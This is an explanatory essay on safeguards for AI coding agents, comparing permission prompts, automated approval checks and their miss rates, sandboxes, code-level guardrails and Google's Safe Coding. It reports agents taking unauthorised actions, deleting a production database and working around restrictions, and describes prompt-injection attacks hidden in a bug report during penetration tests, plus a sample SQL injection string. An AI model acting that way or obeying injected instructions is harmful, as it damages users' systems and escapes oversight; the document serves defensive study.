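Evidence from ordinary use agrees with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, these percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the system may have flagged one mode more readily than the other. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

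### What outside testers found

Anthropic hired two outside groups to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic had never seen.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. When Trajectory Labs turned auto mode's checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. OpenAI's automated check made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated its check.

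Simon Willison had predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agent security in 2026. He would like to be wrong, but he responded to these results by asking for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

Independent researchers have found larger weaknesses in auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it less than two weeks after its launch, on 128 server-maintenance requests that were deliberately vague about the exact target or the risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. The second model reviewed 160 of the 253 actions. Within that group, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different kind of work, and do not think the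 two results contradict each other. A person reviewing such vague requests might also have missed many of the unauthorised actions.

In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19.7% of 682 coding tasks with built-in dangers ended in harm without any approval, compared with 14.8% with auto mode. On a second set of tasks, where the wording of a command gave no sign of the danger, the figures were 71.6% and 62.7%. Both the agent and auto mode's check ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so the results may not apply to auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

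Wu and colleagues instead propose a tool that runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace with the network cut off, then shows a model what the command did. If the model flags a problem, the tool restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second, and the tool blocked only 1% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones. A typical decision took about three seconds. The approach is promising because it gives the developer nothing extra to do, but it works only for effects that the copy can contain, so it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

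A check can also be too permissive even when no harm occurs, if it would allow actions that the task never required. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented such actions to several checks and weighted them by how much damage they could do. Auto mode would have allowed about 30%, compared with 8% to 13% for four research tools. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.4 percentage points, while one of the research tools reduced it by more than 30. But another research tool, in its better configuration, allowed much less than auto mode without reducing completion on these tasks.

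Reported miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. Anthropic measured the lower rate in March on artificial attempts to leak data, and Ji and colleagues found the higher one. The low figures come from tests built around clearly harmful actions. The check will probably miss much more when a developer gives vague instructions.

### OpenAI's combination of sandbox and check

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review* explains that Codex stays inside the same sandbox as before, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to go outside. In the illustrative count of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues put the overall reduction in stops at roughly 200-fold.

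The sandbox handles nearly 93% of the actions before any model has to judge them. The reviewer reduces the remaining friction enough that people have little reason to switch to full access. Claude Code users can combine its sandbox with auto mode in much the same way.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. The two companies used different cases, so the figures can't be used to judge which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. It also leaves the protection of files inside the sandbox to other safeguards, such as backups.

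### Whether safer tools lead to more harm

An automated check makes it practical to leave an agent running for hours. If developers then give agents far more work, total harm could rise even though the check catches a larger share of dangerous actions. This objection is serious because users of radar and anti-lock brakes, two of Rasmussen's examples, offset some of the added safety by taking more risk.

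If agents attempt *N* dangerous actions and a safeguard misses a share *m* of them, *N* × *m* get through. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4%, and auto mode missed 11%. Dangerous attempts would have to rise by a factor of more than 86.4 ÷ 11, or about 7.9, for auto mode to let more through than the testers did. With the 17% miss rate from March, the factor is about 5.1.

The answer depends heavily on how careful the developer was to begin with:

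| Before switching to auto mode | Share missed before | Break-even factor at 11% | Break-even factor at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks at all | 100% | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Approving like the testers | 86.4% | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Careful review that catches 95% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

For a careful reviewer, auto mode lets more dangerous actions through unless dangerous attempts fall by more than half. Anthropic acknowledges that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action properly. The experiment suggests that few people stay this careful through a long session, but for those who do, safety is not a good reason to switch.

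The best available figure for extra delegation is far below these break-even points for typical users. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, the number getting through would still fall by 84% at the lower miss rate and by 75% at the higher one. Adopters may already have been keener users of agents, so auto mode may have caused only part of the 25% increase.

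Pull requests may also understate how much people delegate. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode for research agents that work through the night, and one finished change can follow many hours of experiments. Inside OpenAI, Auto-review already accounts for most of the text that the Codex desktop app processes. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described weekly code changes growing well over eightfold. That growth came from coding agents in general and was measured in lines of code, not dangerous attempts, but it shows how far the volume of agents' work can rise.

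Total harm depends on the kind of work as well as the amount. If developers double the number of dangerous attempts and also let agents handle more valuable systems, the average loss could rise almost fourfold at the 11% miss rate before total harm increased. A higher miss rate would be more serious. Longer assignments leave more for the agent to interpret, so they resemble the vague requests that Ji and colleagues tested. At a miss rate of 70.3%, the break-even factor falls to 1.2, and a 25% increase in attempts would raise total harm unless people were also worse at judging such requests than the testers were at spotting obvious dangers.

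On present evidence, auto mode probably reduces harm for people who were clicking through prompts or had turned them off. Nobody has measured how delegation changes over a year or more. Anthropic and OpenAI could do so by recording how many dangerous actions get through per developer each month, as well as per action, because only the monthly figure would reflect a rise in the number of actions developers delegate.

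### Where people should still look

Wang and colleagues consider human participation in agent security indispensable, and the makers of these checks don't propose to remove it. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. At launch, it also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. OpenAI, whose staff use Auto-review together with a sandbox, describes Auto-review as approving routine requests while still stopping higher-risk ones.

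Asking users for approval seems to do more good when it happens rarely and concerns something they can judge. A plan describes a whole task in ordinary language before the work starts, and users reject 39% of the plans they see. A shell command in the middle of a long session is harder to understand and arrives when the developer is busy with something else.

Claude Code lets developers keep prompts for actions they choose, even in auto mode. A team could require a prompt for any action that touches its live database and leave the rest to the sandbox and the check. Reviewing two such prompts a day, at a minute each, would take less time than clicking through 100 prompts at two seconds each.

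## Safety by design: removing the hazard from the tools

Permission prompts and automated checks are meant to stop a dangerous action just before an agent carries it out. Industrial safety engineers prefer to remove the hazard earlier, while the machine or plant is still being designed.

### The hierarchy of controls

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five ways of protecting workers, with the most effective first. Most of them have a rough equivalent for AI agents:

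| Control | In a workplace | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Change the process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical | Keep the live database's password off the machine |
| Substitution | Use plant-based printing inks instead of solvent-based ones | Give the agent a copy of the data |
| Engineering controls | Fit barriers or ventilation | Run the agent in a sandbox |
| Administrative controls | Train staff and rotate jobs | Write rules and have a person approve actions |
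| Protective equipment | Wear a respirator | No close equivalent |

The first three controls work "without significant human interaction". Once an engineer has removed a chemical from a process, workers no longer have to remember to handle it carefully. A respirator protects a worker only if they fit it correctly every time, and a supervisor has to keep checking. Controls near the bottom of the table therefore use up some of the workers' limited effort every day, while those near the top mostly require effort from the designer, once.

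Elimination and substitution can be the hardest controls to add to an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. Engineering controls can cost more at first than training or respirators, but they tend to cost less to run.

According to the CDC, the best engineering controls prevent users from tampering with them and don't make the work harder. The 1974 seat-belt interlock failed on both counts, as does a sandbox that developers can turn off with one setting and that breaks their builds.

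### What you don't have can't leak

In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough, England. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* credits the disaster with inspiring a 1978 lecture by the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants of this type held large stocks of hot, flammable liquid under pressure because their reactions were inefficient. Most of the raw material passed through unchanged and had to be run through again. A more efficient reaction would have needed less liquid, so less could have leaked.

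Kletz called a design "inherently safer" if it avoids a hazard, for example by using less of a dangerous material or replacing it with a harmless one. He distinguished this from adding protection, such as water sprays or fire insulation, which a plant doesn't need if the material can't burn. A water spray can put out a fire, but somebody or something has to turn it on, and the valves may stick. Insulation works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back.

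Safer materials sometimes work less well. One way to purify helium is to pass it over very cold carbon, which can explode if the gas contains too much oxygen. Using silica gel instead removes that danger because it can't burn, but it is less efficient. That lower efficiency is part of the plant owner's safety cost, *c*.

A safer design may not be widely adopted even if it saves money. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating machine that could halve the cost of distillation equipment while holding less hazardous liquid. Very few plants used it, even within the company that invented it. Managers doubted that rotating equipment was reliable, and distillation was only a small part of a project's total cost, so the saving did not seem worth the risk of delay. Kletz thought companies should buy one or two units to gain experience and have a central department cover any losses, but many no longer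 had a central department that could pay.

Kletz did not promise complete safety and noted that Higee has more moving parts than the equipment it replaces. His main principle still transfers well to agents. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's production database could not have used the access token if the token had not been there.

### How Safe Coding works

In *Safe Coding* (2025), Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, argues that ordinary programming tools make it too easy for well-meaning developers to introduce dangerous flaws, and that responsibility for preventing those flaws should shift from developers to the tools.

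A database query shows the problem. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by name. The programmer builds the query by joining fixed text to whatever the customer types:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"`

If the customer types Smith, the database returns Smith's orders. But an attacker can type `x' OR '1'='1`, and the query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

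One always equals one, so the database returns everybody's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the query. It works because the database cannot distinguish the programmer's part of the text from the attacker's.

In Kern's terms, running a query is a *risky operation*, one that is safe only if its *safety precondition* holds when it runs. Here, the precondition is that no untrusted text has become part of the query's instructions.

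Programmers normally have to ensure this themselves, which is hard in a large program. If one function adds a search term to a query, anyone who calls that function has to know where the term came from. The function is then risky to call too, and so may be the functions that call it. Checking one query can mean tracing text through the whole program.

Training can't prevent every mistake. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a programmer must remember the rule, and programmers get it right 99.9% of the time. The chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so even a very careful team is more likely than not to make at least one mistake.

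Kern's solution is a *safe abstraction*, a software component that meets the precondition itself, whatever its users do with it. For database queries, the security team builds one in four steps:

1. It replaces the vague precondition with a stricter one that a computer can check. A query may contain only text that programmers wrote into the source code.
2. It creates a new type of value, TrustedSqlString, and provides tools for building one that accept only such text.
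3. It wraps the database's query function in a new one that accepts a TrustedSqlString and refuses ordinary text.
4. It blocks direct use of the original function everywhere else.

A type is a label for a kind of value, such as a number, a date or a piece of text. In many languages, a type checker confirms before the program runs that each function will receive the types it expects. A programmer who passes ordinary text to the new query function gets an error, just as if they had passed a date to a function that multiplies numbers.

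To look up an order, the programmer now writes `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?` and supplies the name separately. The database treats the name only as data. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for a customer called "x' OR '1'='1" and finds none. The insecure version will not compile, so the programmer doesn't need to have heard of SQL injection.

Some preconditions are easier to check while the program runs. If a list has ten items, asking for the twelfth can make a program written in C read whatever is stored in memory past the end of the list. Safer languages compare the requested position with the length of the list each time and raise an error if the position is too large. The program may still crash, which could be serious in a medical device, but an attacker can no longer use the mistake to read private data.

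### Making the risky route slower

No program can avoid risky operations, since some code has to send queries to the database. Google confines them to a few components that security experts have reviewed. A developer who tries to use a risky operation elsewhere gets an error that points to the safe alternative. Anyone who still needs the operation must ask the experts to add their component to a list of exceptions.

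Kern says this friction is intentional. It works only if developers almost never need an exception, so the safe components have to cover nearly everything developers normally do. If the safe query function could not sort results, for example, hundreds of developers would request exceptions, and the experts would probably start approving them without much thought.

Safe Coding protects against honest mistakes. Kern admits that a determined programmer could rebuild an attacker's text one character at a time from approved letters and pass it off as trusted. He reports that this has not been a significant problem at Google, because such code looks so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it.

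That assumption may not hold for coding agents. An agent that makes an ordinary mistake gets the same error from the type checker as anyone else. But an agent may also work around a restriction, as one did in a case described in Lyu and colleagues' interviews. An agent told to make a program compile might likewise add its own component to the list of exceptions, so the list should be kept where the agent cannot edit it.

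### Results at Google, and who pays

Kern's earlier article, *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), compares the number of cross-site scripting flaws, which let attackers run their own code in another person's browser, before and after the adoption of safer tools. About ten years earlier, Google tended to find tens of these flaws a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. By 2025, according to Kern, hundreds of complex applications built on the safer tools together averaged less than one report a year. Nobody had reported an SQL injection flaw in more than a decade in the hundreds of applications that used the safe database functions.

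These figures come from the company that designed the method, and they count only reported flaws. Google may also have improved its testing over the same years. But better testing is unlikely to explain so large a drop, and both flaws stayed near the top of the industry's rankings elsewhere. The type checker also gives a reason to expect such a drop, so the evidence is stronger than a before-and-after comparison alone.

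Google pays centrally for a small team of security engineers who maintain the safe components and support many thousands of web developers. Suppose three engineers cost $900,000 a year and 5,000 developers use their work. That is $180 per developer. Building the same components for a single team of ten would cost $90,000 per developer, and the team would almost certainly decide against it.

Google therefore had a central department that could fund a safer design when no single project would, which Kletz found the chemical industry lacked. A small company can't afford such a team, but it can use languages and components that others have already made safe. The remaining work is mostly in converting old code. Google still exempts some older parts of its applications because nobody has converted them, and it attributes some of the remaining cross-site scripting risk to those parts.

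### Rust in Android

Google's experience with its Android operating system suggests that a safer tool can also be faster to work with. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which require programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so can let an attacker read or overwrite data, or take control of the device. The language Rust gives programmers similar control but prevents most of these mistakes, largely by rejecting the code before it runs.

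Around 2019, when memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% in 2025. Kern also describes a dramatic reduction in the number of memory-safety flaws, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common. Most of the existing code was still in C and C++ during this period, so a company can gain a lot without rewriting its old software.

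Vander Stoep also compared how smoothly changes in Rust and C++ went through Google's development process:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions needed before approval, for changes of similar size | About 20% fewer |
| Time spent in code review | About 25% less |
| Medium and large changes that developers later had to undo | About four times fewer |

The last difference matters most for productivity. Undoing a change requires more work and another review, and it can delay other teams. If the figures are right, *c* in the cost inequality is negative for these developers once they know Rust.

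The comparison could still be unfair if Rust attracted better programmers or easier work. To guard against this, Vander Stoep grouped changes by size, checked the trend from 2023 to 2025, and included only code by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust code does slightly more per line, so matching changes by size should, if anything, favour C++.

These steps control for differences between programmers better than for differences between projects. Nobody assigned the work at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for new components with few connections to the rest of Android, while many C++ changes altered old code that other parts depended on. Such changes would be harder to review and more likely to cause trouble in any language. Comparing the same person's changes in both languages, on components of similar age, would be more convincing. The type of project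 could plausibly explain the 25% difference in review time, but it would need to have a very large effect to explain all of the fourfold difference in undone changes.

The figures also leave out the time developers spend learning Rust. The gap in review time grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep guesses that this was due to the team's growing expertise. A team that switches this year will probably be slower at first.

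Google claims that Rust code has more than 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than C and C++. This is based on one potential vulnerability, which developers found in an image-decoding component, among about 5 million lines of Rust in Android. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The ratio is 5,000, which Google cautiously rounds down.

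The exact multiple is unreliable, but the improvement is clearly very large. A standard 95% interval for a count of one flaw runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the reduction could be as small as 900-fold or far larger than 5,000-fold. Age is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people have searched the C and C++ code for many years, whereas much of the Rust is recent. But even if nine more flaws remained undiscovered in the Rust, its rate would still be 500 times lower than the historical rate for C and C++, at which 5 million lines would have had about 5,000 flaws.

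The one flaw also shows why a safer language still needs other safeguards. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can use operations that the compiler cannot fully check. In this case, Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, had placed protected areas around the data that turned a possible attack into a crash. Google fixed the flaw before releasing the code.

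### When a simple tool is too hard to use

A safe component protects only those who manage to use it. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, tested this with encryption libraries, which scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Older libraries require programmers to choose a method, a key length and other settings, and a wrong choice can make the encryption easy to break. Some newer ones come with most of these settings already chosen.

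The researchers emailed about 52,000 Python programmers who had shared code on GitHub, and 256 of them completed the study. Each worked with one of five libraries, assigned largely at random. PyNaCl, Keyczar and cryptography.io were advertised as easy to use, while PyCrypto and M2Crypto were not. The programmers imagined they were writing an app for volunteers who collect sensitive information in dangerous places. Some had to create and store a secret key and encrypt a message with it. Others did similar tasks with a public and private key pair, and also checked a digital certificate.

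Among solutions that worked, those written with the three simpler libraries were much more likely to be secure than those written with PyCrypto. Acar and colleagues estimate that Keyczar did best, at almost "25×" PyCrypto. This is a ratio of odds, so reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference. If 20% of PyCrypto solutions were secure, the odds would be 1 to 4. Odds 25 times as high would be 25 to 4, so 86% of Keyczar solutions would be secure, a little over four times the PyCrypto rate.

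Keyczar users attempted 91 tasks and produced 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure, so only about 20% of the tasks ended in working, secure code. By contrast, people using cryptography.io or PyNaCl produced working code for nearly 90% of the simpler, single-key tasks.

Keyczar was hard to use mostly because of its documentation, which gave few examples and did not explain how to create a key from within a program. One participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." A safe tool that is too hard to use can lead programmers to switch to a less secure one. Those who give up on Keyczar, for example, might turn to PyCrypto, which participants preferred but with which they wrote much less secure code.

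Documentation also affected security directly. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an outdated encryption method, and nine of them mentioned websites with insecure sample code. Missing features caused other mistakes. PyNaCl encrypted messages safely but offered no way to store a key under a password, so many users devised their own insecure methods. cryptography.io did well on tasks its simple functions covered but poorly on tasks that required its lower-level ones. None of the libraries gave enough help with certificates, and only 22% of the certificate solutions worked and none were secure.

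In 78 of 396 tasks, about one in five, programmers believed that an insecure solution was secure. A type checker would have an advantage here over a good manual, because it reports mistakes to programmers who aren't looking for them. Acar and colleagues cite earlier research on web applications, which found that protections a framework applied automatically improved security, while programmers readily forgot those they had to apply by hand.

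The participants were unpaid volunteers, and most people who started the study dropped out. More gave up on Keyczar and M2Crypto than on the other libraries, so those who finished with these two were probably unusually persistent, and ordinary programmers might do even worse. The libraries also differed in design and documentation, so the effects of each are hard to separate. Even so, the results suggest that anyone who builds a safe component for agent developers should test whether ordinary developers can finish a real task with it and supply sample code that is safe to copy.

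### CISA's call for software that is secure by design

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began Secure by Design, a campaign to get software companies to take more responsibility for their customers' safety. Cybersecurity Dive describes the approach as voluntary. The campaign's main achievement was a seven-part pledge to make progress on matters such as multifactor login, default passwords and security updates. About 300 companies had signed it by April 2025.

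That month the two officials who led the campaign, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned. *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that their departure left the campaign's future uncertain. CISA then lost more than a third of its staff during 2025, according to *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (Axios, 2026). When CISA published a new strategic plan in October 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from the cuts.

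In a review from August 2026, CISA nevertheless continues to urge software makers to remove whole classes of flaws and publish plans for dealing with the rest (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and 41.5% of them belong to types that have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. One of these types is SQL injection, which programmers have known how to prevent for decades. Since the technical solutions already exist, CISA blames organisational culture and slow adoption of secure design.

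In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026), the campaign's former leaders, now outside government, announced a non-profit organisation with the same aim. They argue that the software industry rewards speed to market over customers' safety, and that the burden falls on the people least able to carry it.

Their diagnosis helps explain why Google's success has been hard to copy through a pledge. Google builds its safe components for its own developers, so it saves money when those components prevent a flaw in Gmail. A company that sells software to others pays the whole cost of making it safe, but its customers suffer much of the harm if it is unsafe. A voluntary pledge barely changes that difference between *L* and *H*.

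## Ready-made safeguards for people who build agents

Companies without a security team like Google's need safe parts built by others, which are harder to design for agents than for ordinary programs. The safe version of Kern's database query keeps the customer's text separate, as data, but a language model receives the builder's rules, the customer's message and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* concludes that current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

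Writing a rule in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The model usually does, but later text from an attacker or a persuasive customer can override the rule.

### A rule in the prompt or a rule in the program

Suppose an airline's agent can look up bookings and cancel tickets. Its prompt prohibits canceling a trip once the customer has flown any part of it. A customer who flew out on Monday asks on Wednesday for a refund of the whole ticket. If the model overlooks the rule, or decides that this customer deserves an exception, it requests the cancellation and the harness carries it out.

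The airline could put the rule in the cancellation tool instead:

`if trip.legs_flown > 0: return "Refused: the customer has already flown part of this trip"`

The tool gets the number of flown legs from the airline's own records. The model can still request the cancellation, but nothing the customer writes will make it go through. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls this a symbolic guardrail, a check that ordinary program code carries out. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a second model's judgement, so it can make bad actions less likely but can't rule them out.

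The difference matters most to a business with many customers. If an agent followed the rule 99.9% of the time and received 1,000 improper requests a day, it would still grant about one a day. Customers who discovered this could keep trying until the agent granted their request.

### What simple rules can enforce

In an April 2026 study, Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents, to see whether each stated its requirements precisely enough to check an agent's actions against them. Forty-nine stated no requirements and relied on the agent's common sense, which leaves a programmer with nothing to write a check for. Another 19 gave only general goals. *SafePro*, for example, told agents not to fulfil "anything unsafe" without explaining what counts as unsafe. Only seven had verifiable rules, and in two of those the rules applied to single tasks.

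The researchers then looked at individual requirements for three kinds of agent: an airline service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. They considered six kinds of guardrail:

| Kind of guardrail | Example for the airline agent |
|---|---|
| Check on a tool request | Confirm that the ticket belongs to this customer before cancelling it |
| Required format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool request nor a message to the customer |
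| Fixed confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm |
| Fixed reply | Show a prewritten summary after a cancellation |
| Required order | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Control of information flow | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |

These guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Checks on tool requests alone covered about two thirds of the 93. Only five needed controls on the order of actions or the flow of information, which take more work to build. The medical rules are weaker evidence than the others because a language model wrote them, though the researchers did not tell it that they would ask about enforcement.

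The remaining requirements covered tone (such as staying neutral), not making things up, following a set procedure in conversation, and using common sense. One rule that required common sense was that the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks. A company could instead block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". The program can enforce this cruder rule, but will sometimes turn away a customer who asked in other words.

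### Safety and task success

To see whether guardrails cost performance, as many builders fear, Hong and colleagues ran the same agents with the rules only in the prompt, and then with guardrails as well:

| Agent and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
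| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, no task broke an enforceable rule. This is true by definition, since the researchers used the guardrails to detect violations, so the column on completed tasks is more informative. Completion rose in every case, although the two airline increases could be due to chance in a test of only 50 tasks. The likely reason is that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try something permitted, whereas an agent that breaks a rule without noticing finishes with the wrong result.

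The medical agent broke a rule in 62% of tasks when simulated users deliberately tried to make it do so. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and the airline results suggest that newer models will break fewer rules. Even so, it is hard to argue against a check that takes a few lines of code and appears to help the agent finish its work, which means its *c* in the cost inequality may be negative.

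A guardrail is only as reliable as the facts it uses. To check who owned a ticket, the researchers added a user ID to the cancellation request, but the model supplied that ID, so an attacker might get the model to supply the ticket owner's ID. A company that sells guardrails should take the ID from the customer's login, where the model can't change it.

### Sandboxes that a builder adds with one call

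Rules like these suit an agent with a short list of tools. Many agents also write and run their own programs, and nobody can list in advance everything a program might do. These agents need a sandbox, and experienced teams can set one up incorrectly.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM attacked two commercial agent products in 2025 to find their weaknesses. One product was an assistant that finds bugs in code on GitHub and proposes fixes. The testers hid instructions in a bug report so that a person reading the page would not see them, but the agent read and followed them. By misusing commands that the product allowed, the testers then ran their own programs on its servers, where they could reach copies of other projects' code.

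The other product let people design and publish their own agents. The testers found that an agent could run any code on the platform's servers and connect to any outside address. The servers also held certificates and details of internal services, and files from one session remained in later ones.

The teams had thought about safety but relied on weak measures. The GitHub assistant's developers considered anyone who sent it a bug report to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". They also used lists of allowed and forbidden commands, but these didn't account for everything the allowed commands could do. They trusted the company's existing monitoring, which was meant to detect suspicious outsiders rather than a trusted insider like the agent. The design platform had few restrictions because its builders assumed that users would add safeguards before deploying an agent,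 which left the hardest work to the people who knew least about it.

Two products are too few to show how common these mistakes are. But both came from companies with formal security reviews, and a small team without them is unlikely to do better.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that builders should not have to become experts in securing agents, and call on researchers to provide "plug-and-play" tools, such as hardened sandboxes that a builder adds with a simple call from a program. A builder might replace the line that runs agent-written code on the company's server with one that sends the code to the sandbox. The sandbox would start a disposable machine with no passwords and no open network, run the code, return the result and delete the machine. That would have prevented most of what the testers did after they got in, though not the hidden instructions themselves. Eykholt and colleagues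 give the proposal one paragraph and have not built or tested such a tool.

Several products already come close for coding agents, including Docker's sandboxes. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, describe a free one that combines four safeguards:

- A container keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer. 
- A firewall limits which outside addresses it can reach.
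- A vault holds the access keys and adds them to the agent's messages only after those messages have left the container, so the agent never sees them.
- A separate copy of the project's code receives the agent's changes, and a person decides which of them to pass on to the real project.

Terok's developers had expected the container to be enough, and added the other safeguards as they noticed what it left unprotected. Warski's container had also left the network open. To install Terok, the user runs one command and a setup step, then registers access keys and creates a project. A builder who would have stopped at the container therefore gets the other three safeguards with almost no extra work.

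Terok still involves some friction. Its firewall can notify the user when the agent tries a new address, and frequent notifications could cause approval fatigue. Reviewing code changes also takes attention, although the user can review the finished work without following the steps that led to it. Vyskočil and colleagues describe Terok's design but don't measure how well it resists attacks or how long people keep using it.

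Too many settings can undo a safeguard as well. Eykholt and colleagues found that the personal assistant OpenClaw lets users write lists of permitted actions at four levels, with complicated rules about which list takes precedence. A user can easily permit something by accident, and an automatic audit may miss the mistake because the settings are valid, even though they don't match what the user wanted.

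### When a model writes the code

Models write more and more of the code that needs safeguards. A programmer can get a login page from a coding agent in a minute, and the easiest thing to do is use it unchanged. The safety of the product then depends heavily on what the model writes when nobody mentions security.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested whether a model writes safer code if it receives security requirements just before it starts. Farinha had already written a manual of such requirements and a server that agents can consult. The agent sends the server a description of its task, and the server returns the requirements that seem relevant, such as checking all outside input, but doesn't return any code.

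In the first experiment, Claude Code wrote solutions to 59 short Python tasks from a benchmark called DualGauge, once with the requirements and once without:

| Result on 59 tasks | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all security tests | 26 (44%) | 46 (78%) |
| Passed all tests of whether the code works | 25 (42%) | 20 (34%) |
| Passed both sets of tests | 12 (20%) | 18 (31%) |

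The improvement in security is too large to be chance, but the rise from 12 to 18 could be, and Farinha had named that measure in advance as the main one.

One task asked for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. The version written with the requirements rejected any position in the sequence above 100,000. The version written without them had no limit, and when tested with an enormous position, it ran for a minute until the test program stopped it. The language model that graded the results passed both versions, so some real improvements did not affect the score.

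The second experiment used BaxBench, which runs real attacks against complete web applications. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 applications under each condition. The number that both worked and resisted every attack rose by only one, from 17 to 18. As a share of working applications, that was a rise from 65% to 86%, mainly because the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21. When a coding agent wrote the applications instead, the number that were working and secure fell slightly, from 16 to 15 with one web framework and from 18 to 16 with another.

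Many of the failures came from strict checks. One application refused to start because the test gave it a secret key only 11 characters long. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". When Farinha replaced such values with more realistic ones in the agent's tests, the requirements did better with one framework (20 applications against 17) and equally well with the other (19 each). Farinha chose this correction after seeing the results, so the comparison needs repeating. A developer in a hurry might also delete a check that stops an application from starting.

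Farinha tested his own product, with one attempt per task, after adjusting the agent's instructions in trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks. The experiments are decent evidence that models can apply more security knowledge than they do unprompted, but they don't yet show that developers end up with more software that is both secure and working.

A separate set of results, which BaxBench's creators published and Farinha cites, does not involve the manual or the server. These results compare three prompts given to Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over 14 programming environments:

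| Prompt | Correct and secure | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 0.561 | 0.862 |
| A general reminder to follow security best practices | 0.661 | 0.847 |
| A list of the weaknesses that the tests check | 0.686 | 0.809 |

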